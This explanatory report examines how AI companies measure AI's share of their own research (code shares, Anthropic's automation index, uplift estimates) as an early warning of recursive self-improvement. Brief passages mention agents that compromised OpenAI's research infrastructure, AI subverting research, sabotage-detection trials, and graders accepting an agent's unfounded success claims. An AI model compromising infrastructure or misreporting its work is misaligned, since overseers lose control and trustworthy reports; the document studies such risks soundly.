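# Measuring AI's role in AI research as an early warning of recursive self-improvement

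## Background: how AI research is done and what a warning would have to show

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable models, now use those models for part of the research that leads to the next ones. This research, called AI R&D, consists of choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and training models, for safety as well as capability. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their competitors have begun to publish figures from their research departments that bear on how far this process has gone. The usefulness of these figures depends on how the research works and on which claim they support.

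### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model starts with choosing what to try. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a different mix of training text would improve the model's mathematics. The team writes code to test the idea, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares their scores. Many ideas fail at this stage, and the team tests the rest on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one. The computing power used in these trials is called experiment compute. It doesn't include the power a company uses for the final training run or for serving customers.

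Ideas that work in testing go into the large training run. Its first stage, pre-training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Companies plan these runs and reserve the hardware months ahead, and staff watch for faults during each run. Further training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a broken program, in an artificial environment. A grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff evaluate the model's abilities and check for misbehaviour during and after training, and they use the results to help decide what to try next.

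Real pipelines are messier than this sequence, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a task list modelled on a standard database of American occupations, sorts the work by activity. It lists more than sixty tasks under six phases, which are deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work more crudely by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, choose experiments and make sense of odd results, while research engineers write the code, keep runs going and fix bugs.

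AI helps most on the engineering side. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of coding agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) used by the company's researchers into Epoch AI's phases of research. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, and technical help and run monitoring had grown markedly, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

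Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a good example of the same kind of work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Anthropic's model, Claude, access to the computing cluster with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days.

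AI also produces material for training. An employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Models filter training data and grade other models' answers at a scale no human staff could match. AI helps less consistently with choosing research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. But Anthropic still reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals, and at OpenAI people set the research priorities and decide what to scale up.

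### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

Companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some apply the term to any contribution that AI makes to improving models, and others only to AI that does the whole job by itself, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI call the second, stronger sense "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor with no human help.

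The weak kind of recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The strong kind has not happened, as Anthropic wrote in June. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of it at 60% by the end of 2028. He means a system that can create its own successor with no human involvement.

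The strong and weak senses are easy to confuse. In March 2026 Elon Musk said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "every successive model is built by the one before it". He went on to say that the process was not yet fully automated, so his claim fits the weak sense, and his competitors could say the same. Without that qualification, listeners would think he meant the strong sense, with Grok making the next Grok. The abbreviation "RSI" adds to the confusion. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI's September post uses it without ever spelling it out.

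Much of the danger may lie between the two senses of recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the discussion of AI R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected, among other things, that the argument did not account for how much research might speed up before AI could do all of it. A company can therefore truthfully deny strong recursive self-improvement while its research is already going much faster than before.

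### The warning as an argument

In the mid-1960s, the early computer scientist I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one even better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good began with a machine that already outdid people. Today's warning begins with partial help, so it needs more steps to reach a similar conclusion:

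1. AI does more of the research. The quantity to measure is the automation share, the fraction of a defined body of research work that AI carries out at a stated level of independence.
2. Therefore more research gets done. Here the quantity is uplift: how many times more a person or team produces with AI than the same person or team would produce without it.
3. Therefore models improve faster. Acceleration is how many times faster they are improving than in a stated earlier period.
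4. Therefore the better models speed up the next round of research by still more.

Any of the three "therefores" can fail, and a measurement can support one step and leave the next unproven.

When AI does more of the work in a research project, the pace of research may rise by much less. Suppose coding takes three quarters of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project now takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of its former time, so it goes about three times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only four times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go.

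Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is good evidence that AI does a lot of the coding but much weaker evidence about research, because coding is only part of the job, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains. Kwa does calculate that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, but he has to assume that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

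More research does not necessarily mean faster improvement. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so agents may not be responsible for all of the rise. Some of the extra experiments may also be uninteresting. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably be slower than these counts suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up more and more of researchers' effort.

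Faster AI progress alone is not enough to show that AI's help was the cause. A company that doubles its computing power may get better models sooner with the same researchers working just as they did before.

The last step requires more than a speed-up. If AI makes research twice as fast as people working unaided this year, and still twice as fast next year, models improve faster than they once did but the gains aren't compounding. Compounding has begun if the speed-up itself grows, say from two to three to five times, because each model is a better researcher than the last. For that to happen, the gains from each round must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next ones.

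Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about where the chain from automated AI research to accelerating progress might break. In the scenario that Toner and colleagues call an explosion, every link holds. AI does a growing fraction of the work, productivity rises tenfold and then a hundredfold, and bottlenecks are soon overcome. In a "fizzle", automation also grows, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off. Others expected Amdahl's law to limit the speedup, because people would still be needed for tasks such as inventing whole research programmes. In the fourth scenario, an expanding pie, progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution.

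Data may not settle which picture is right, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. If models are clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a limit on their general intelligence and the other sees poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over more tasks, one side sees momentum, while the other suspects that those were the easy tasks and that progress will stall on the rest. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Their conclusion applies most strongly to the long-run course of AI progress. The right data could help a good deal with the narrower question of whether research output or the pace of improvement has risen so far.

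### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the effect people care about, and a lagging one moves after it. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are leading indicators because a model must be able to do a job before anyone can hand the job over to it. Records of how a company uses AI come later, but they describe real work.

Benchmarks can give early signals, but those signals can be a poor guide to real-world effects. GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from knowledge work in 44 occupations, looked like a promising early sign of job automation. Models beat its human baseline soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI stayed muted, as Epoch AI pointed out. A test that has to run quickly and be scored automatically can only contain well-defined tasks with clear endings, whereas much of AI research is messy and open-ended.

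A lagging indicator may reveal a change too late for anyone to act on it. If AI took over research quickly, for example, a company might sideline its researchers well before its headcount showed any change. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the effect in question. The share of code that AI writes lags behind AI's ability to write code, but it would rise before the pace of model improvement did, provided that more AI-written code leads to faster improvement.

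Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does almost every research task, but progress is no faster than before because one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, limits the pace. If AI later learned to do that activity too, the share of tasks automated would rise by only a point or two, while the pace of research would jump.

### A proposal for fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues set out fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They sorted the metrics into four groups by how the data is collected.

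| Family | Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests on AI systems | Scores on AI R&D tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; trials of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in compute efficiency |
| Survey | Questions to research staff | AI use and self-reported productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
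| Operational | Monitoring of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work, by level of review; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| Organisational | Company records and policies | Number and performance of researchers; division of computing power among uses; computing's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

None of these measures is enough alone, because each has innocent explanations. Computing's share of spending might rise because AI is replacing labour, or because chips have become more expensive. A company could check how its use of computing power is changing. A shift towards agents working for its own staff, relative to serving customers, would suggest that AI is replacing labour. Other measures are more alarming in combination. If AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also become more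 common, the company may have an oversight gap, meaning that AI-run research needs more human understanding and control than it gets.

The metrics cover the four-step argument unevenly. Chan and colleagues mark ten of the fourteen as evidence of how far automation has gone, and only five as evidence about AI progress. Of those five, only compute efficiency tracks progress directly, by measuring how much less computing power is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. It cannot separate AI's contribution from that of better data, human ideas or larger training runs. A single year's gain also cannot show whether AI progress is driving further progress. To find that out, a company would have to track the figure over several generations of models and work out how much of each gain came from using the previous model.

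## How much of the research work AI does

An automation share is a fraction, so anyone who quotes one has to say what it is a fraction of. The total could be lines of code, tasks, experiments, hours of work or computing power. It also matters how independently AI must work before a piece of work counts as AI's. If each piece of work has a weight, the definition is:

share at level L = (weight of the work that AI does at level L or above) ÷ (weight of all the work)

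Company statements often give either the share of research work that AI does or how independently it does it, but not both. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This describes a level of independence, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its research consists of such tasks. A statement like "AI writes 80% of our code" gives a share without indicating how independently the AI works.

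### One week of work, three different shares

A researcher might spend a week testing a new way to filter training text, with AI helping throughout, and then add up what the AI did.

| What she counts | Total | AI's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Trial runs launched | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Hours of judgement | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The judgement consisted of choosing the filter, finding a fair comparison, working out whether an odd result came from a bug, and deciding whether to try the idea on a larger model. AI settled some minor questions, such as the settings for the trial runs, which would have taken her two hours. She did the rest herself.

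All three shares are correct, and each also depends on how independently AI must work for its output to count. Suppose she dictated 500 of AI's 800 lines function by function, and AI wrote the other 300 from a one-sentence request. AI's share of the code is 80% if closely directed work counts and 30% if it doesn't.

The table counts AI's work in the hours a person would have needed, because AI can finish in four minutes what takes a person a day. If the table used AI's own running time, AI's share of the judgement would be close to zero.

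### Shares of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The 80% figure is probably a slight undercount, because Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote what has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

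Chan and colleagues cite a statement, made on an earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. The two companies shouldn't be ranked by these numbers, because the Google figure is some months older and "new code" may not mean the same thing as lines merged into production.

Like the volume of code per engineer, these shares cover only part of research. A count of lines gives a long, routine configuration file more weight than a three-line change to the way a model learns. It also doesn't measure how independently the AI works. One Anthropic employee reported in the spring having written no code for about five months. AI's share of that person's code is 100%, whether the employee specifies every function or only states a goal.

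The code share will also soon stop being useful as a warning. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code once Claude writes it as well as they do, and says the two are already roughly equal. Once staff stop, the share will stay near 100% however much the rest of the research changes.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published a broader measure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company proposed to track how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It built a prototype for the first of these, called the R&D Automation Index.

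The index borrows its scale from the task list that Epoch AI had published in June:

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking something up | Works as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
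| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI drew up its list of tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming. It split a task when it thought AI would take over two parts of it at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely where they depend on research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste. Its staff then rated every task from 0 to 5, and they admit the ratings were quite subjective.

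Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined its own work records, including staff messages on Slack and other internal documents. These are better evidence than outsiders' impressions. The top level, AL5, also seems somewhat stricter in Anthropic's version. To reach it, an AI system would have to find a problem, decide what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

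In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. (Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no measured area reached full autonomy. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves roughly two thirds of the total at AL3, so a person was still directing closely and making the decisions in most of Anthropic's research.

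The work may have changed less abruptly than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. Suppose a company has 100 equally important tasks, all at AL3, and 26 of them move up to AL4. The share of tasks that AI leads goes from zero to 26%, but the average level rises only from 3 to 3.26. The line between the two levels is also blurred. A person who "makes the decisions" at AL3 and one who "corrects course" at AL4 could be doing much the same thing, so two honest graders could put the same task at different levels.

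Still, working habits at Anthropic almost certainly changed, and the direction of the index is easier to trust than its exact value. OpenAI, using different data, found that its own researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks to AI during the same months.

### Problems with weights, records and graders

The share of research work that AI does depends heavily on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. AI now leads the coding, and she spends two hours supervising it and still spends 20 on everything else. AI leads half of her work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only 2 hours out of 22, or 9%, if they are weighted by the hours she spends now. Weighting by current hours makes a task count less as AI gets better at it, because people spend less time on it.

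Weights based on AI's activity would have the opposite bias, because agents generate far more text when they code than when people do the planning. Statisticians make a similar choice when they measure inflation using either last year's shopping or this year's. A company could calculate its index with several sets of weights. If AI led about a quarter of the work under all of them, the choice of weights would hardly matter. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has encouraged its competitors to publish similar metrics, but two companies with different weights could report very different shares for the same kind of work.

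Work records can mislead too. OpenAI has an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Posts there have declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Staff say agents are excellent at this kind of troubleshooting. Automation removed the messages that an index built on chat records would use to find the task, so such an index could miss a good deal of automated work. It could also miss human work that leaves no record, such as thinking about a problem on the way home.

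Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for grading AI's work and that using AI to do it carries a risk, Business Today reports. A grader that reads only an agent's transcript may accept the agent's claim that it succeeded, or miss a repair that a person made later elsewhere. The score can also rise with no change in the work if the company upgrades the grader between measurements.

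Both companies already use AI judges for related figures. Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks, which reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's classifier also showed rising success rates, but the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks can't be scored, so leaving them out was sensible, but it probably excludes much of the messiest research.

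Checking an AI grader takes fairly little effort. People can grade a random sample of the same work, and the company can run one fixed version of the grader over every month's records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal data, so those evaluators would be well placed to do both.

### Tasks that vanish and tasks that appear

Automation changes which tasks research involves, as well as who does them. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that people write to share an experiment's results, which AI systems may have other ways to pass on. If a memo is no longer needed, it should probably be removed from the total number of tasks rather than counted as one AI failed to take over. Epoch AI also concedes that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list of human tasks would then miss most of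 the work.

AI's share of research work can rise because of new tasks, without AI taking over anything that people used to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that together reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research, of which AI leads 10, and AI then adds 20 hours of cleanup that no person would have been assigned to do. AI now leads 30 of 120 hours, so its share has risen from 10% to 25%, although it still leads only 10% of the original research.

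People also take on new tasks, mostly checking AI's work. For example, Chan and colleagues say researchers may start spending time reading AI logs. They warn that staff surveys can miss both these new tasks and the ones people no longer do. Researchers may stop mentioning a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

One solution is to report both AI's share of a fixed list of tasks from a chosen starting date and its share of all the work the company is doing now. A large difference between the two would mean that much of AI's current share was work added since the starting date.

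### Who runs the experiments?

A company could measure AI's part in experiments, which are more central to research than code is. For each experiment, it would record whether a person or an AI system proposed it, launched it and analysed the result. AI's share may differ widely between these three steps. For example, AI could launch 90% of a team's experiments while people proposed nearly all of them.

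Much of the data already exists. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to label the jobs that staff and agents send to a computing cluster, and another to label the logs of internal agents. Experiments launched by agents should be easy to find in these logs, provided that agents' jobs aren't recorded under researchers' names. It is harder to tell who proposed an experiment, since the idea may come from a long exchange between a researcher and an agent. For high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues propose asking whether AI offered options for people to choose from, supplied analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The same questions would work for experiments.

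The company would also need a rule for what counts as one experiment. If an agent tries 100 settings of the same program, the company could count that as one experiment or as 100. Weighting experiments by the computing power they use would keep many tiny trials from outweighing a few large ones.

Neither Anthropic's June publication nor OpenAI's September one includes these shares. OpenAI publishes the number of experiments per active experimenter and sorts what its agents write by phase of research, but neither measure shows what fraction of the experiments began with AI.

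Anthropic has described one project in which AI's share would have been 100% on all three measures. Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents designed every experiment in their own attempt and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a count of experiments would leave out that work.

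Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can propose a good next step in ordinary research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the second Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude would have been useful for catching mistakes, but letting it choose every step would have made many sessions worse.

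OpenAI's data also shows that, over the six months before its report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. A log that recorded only who started and finished each task would overstate AI's share of the work.

### Spending on agents

Companies can measure some signs of automation, such as how much their researchers use AI agents, without grading any tasks. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from only modest use of agents at the start of the year. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. The member at the 90th percentile was using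 more than $7,000 worth a day.

Agents in the research organisation were also running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of work, so this ratio does not show that agents now do 76% of it (3.1 parts out of 4.1). An agent may spend an hour repeating a failed attempt or doing a week's worth of programming. Several may also work on the same problem so that a researcher can keep the best answer. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform has the same weakness.

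How a company divides its computing power is a better guide. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the amount that goes to internal agents with the amount that goes to customers, which helps to separate automation from the company's general growth.

Figures that Anthropic published in September to show how much it devotes to safety also give a rough upper limit on AI's share of its research. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D went to safety work. For R&D driven by AI, the share was about 12%. If AI-driven R&D had used more than half of the total computing power, its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6% that went to all safety work. AI-driven R&D therefore used at most about half of the total that week, and could have used far less, assuming that the two percentages rest on the same definitions.

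The division of computing power can also shift for unrelated reasons. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. Such a drop raises the share going to everything else, including internal agents, even if nobody delegates more work. Better hardware could also allow a company to run many more agents without giving them a larger share of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

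Computing's share of all research spending, known as the capital share, can rise quickly without any automation. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, a capital share of 75%. The next year, it doubles its research staff at the same pay and spends four times as much on computing for larger training runs. It now spends $12 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 86%, even if the researchers work exactly as before. Fourfold growth is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about that much each year.

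### Researchers' time and the number of researchers

Changes in how researchers spend their time would be harder to attribute to causes other than automation. Chan and colleagues propose software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and records the time spent on activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI system or reviewing its output. They would regard a shift from doing the research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. Such monitoring raises privacy concerns. It would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and time is an imperfect measure of effort, since an hour of checking an agent's analysis may be more tiring than an hour of writing one. New company priorities can also change how researchers spend their time, so interpreting the data would require some context.

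The number of researchers is easier to collect but much more likely to be misread. Chan and colleagues point out that it can stay high or even increase as AI takes over their work, until automation is nearly complete.

Suppose a project takes four days of coding and one day of judgement, so a researcher finishes one a week. If AI takes over all the coding, the same researcher can finish five a week, and each new hire adds five times as many projects as before. This gives a company with plenty of ideas, and enough computing power to test them, good reason to recruit, so automating four fifths of the job increases its headcount.

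This reverses if AI learns to do the fifth day's work too. Another researcher then adds little, and the company may stop hiring or start cutting staff. Headcount could therefore rise through most of the transition and fall only at the end. Funding, competition for staff and changes in strategy also affect hiring, so a rising headcount is not evidence that people still do most of the work.

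## How much more research gets done

A company can hire more researchers and give AI more of their work without finishing much more research. Throughput is the number of outputs per unit of time, such as experiments finished per month, and a company can count it. Uplift also depends on what the same people would have produced without AI, which nobody can count, so every figure for uplift is an estimate.

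### From one task to a whole company

The gain from AI usually shrinks as the unit gets larger. Suppose a researcher writes code eight times faster with AI. Amdahl's law gives the effect on her whole job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

S is how many times faster the whole job goes, p is the share of her time that the sped-up work used to take, and k is how many times faster that work now goes. If coding was 40% of the job, S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5. Even instant coding would raise S to only about 1.7. She would gain more from modest help with her other tasks than from even faster coding. If AI also doubled her speed at analysing results, which used to take another 30% of her time, the whole job would go twice as fast.

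The company gains less than she does, because its researchers share reviewers, managers and computers. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code, and employees have come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at an AI safety research organisation, gives a rough formula for the limit set by computing power in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

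research speed-up = (staff speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

If everyone worked 1.5 times as fast with the same computing power, research would go about 1.3 times as fast. An eightfold speedup on one task therefore raises the company's overall research speed by less than a third. The exponents behind this estimate are guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for the staff exponent.

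Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but in practice they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In a May 2026 example from METR, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so he writes four documents and eight changes a day. His old day's work would now take six hours, an uplift of 1.33. His new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in the value of his work lies somewhere between the two, because the extra changes have some value, but not enough to justify spending an hour on each.

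Measures of the speedup from AI can differ widely. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, METR calculates a speedup of 1.67 times on the old tasks, 2.24 times in value and 3 times on the new tasks. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. A researcher who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour has saved a week only if she would otherwise have spent a week building one.

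### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code measures throughput, and the company gives two baselines for it. The introduction to its June publication compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The choice of baseline makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and only began to climb in 2025. If it averaged 1.5 times the old level that year, an eightfold rise over 2024 would be a 7.3-fold rise over the 2021–2025 average.

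Code per contributor recently rose steeply, from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. These figures are averages, although Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", so a few very prolific people could be pulling them up. A contributor is anyone who has written some of the code in the past twelve months, which could include people outside research.

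Anthropic points out that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and says it doesn't reward people for writing more of them. That helps, since such rewards would make the count worthless, but staff may still write code that adds little to research.

### Kwa's calculation

Kwa's July 2026 derivation is the most careful attempt to estimate research output from this count. He assumes that new and old lines of code are equally valuable, that coding took half of researchers' time before AI (roughly the median answer when he asked people), and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

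He then needs a rule for how code and other work combine into research. The simplest is a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Amdahl's law gives an uplift of only 1.78 for the same eightfold speed-up and half share of coding, because it measures how much faster researchers would finish the old week's work. Kwa's researchers instead keep coding for half the week and produce eight times as much code, and the extra code has some value. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken four and a half weeks, with four spent on coding and half a week on everything else. The uplift for the same researchers is therefore 1.78 on old tasks, 2.83 in value and 4.5 on new tasks.

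Cobb-Douglas fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and nobody knows whether it fixes it correctly. Kwa therefore tries a more general formula in which this can vary. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is low if code is nearly useless without more thinking and discussion to go with it, and high if code can replace them. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. Writing M for the rise in code output, g for the speed-up in coding and U for the uplift, he finds that

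M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

He knows M, so he can solve for the rest, provided that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

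The estimated uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift time to the other work, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce an eightfold rise in code. If code is a good substitute, they would code nearly all week, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same rise. These differences nearly cancel because a given speed-up in coding adds less to total research when code is a poor substitute.

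This stability is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to the eightfold rise used here. For a twentyfold rise, the same equations give an uplift between 3.4 and 6.0 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. If Anthropic's code output keeps climbing, the calculation will become less informative each quarter.

The result is also more sensitive to the share of researchers' time that went to coding. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share, so it exceeds 2 only if the share was more than a third. At 40%, the uplift is 2.3. Kwa kept the share at half throughout and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

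Kwa relaxes the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes scripts than with the code for a large training run, and most of the additional lines may be scripts. When he assumes a much smaller gain on high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before, because AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and others without it added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. At Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2. But Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness can't explain much of the rise from 2.5 to eight times.

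Researchers may also be writing code that hardly matters. At METR, people have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. In the model, researchers also divide their time to get the most research done, but some may write code with AI because they enjoy it.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single metric. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Under Cobb-Douglas, that implies an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about which employees the average covers.

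The disagreement is about how much more useful code Anthropic's engineers now produce. If coding is half the job, the uplift is above 2 only if they produce more than four times as much as before. The eightfold count doesn't settle whether they do, because some of the added code may not be useful. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by sampling old and new code and removing every line that doesn't affect what the program does. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The full uplift could be higher, because his models leave out any help that AI gives with other work. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, his figure of 2.83 would become 3.2.

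### Asking the staff

Asking people how much more they produce with AI avoids having to decide what a line of code is worth. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition is sensible because it is meant to exclude "Cadillac tasks", which people wouldn't have done without AI.

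But this was a Slack poll, and Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's definition. It expects the true uplift was somewhat lower but still finds the overall claim plausible. METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and by October the self-reported uplift had risen to about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

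Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, among them software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and about the value of the work. The median answer for speed was 3. For value, METR put the question in three ways:

- How long would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
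- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. We would expect a gap between speed and value if people were spending some of their time on Cadillac tasks.

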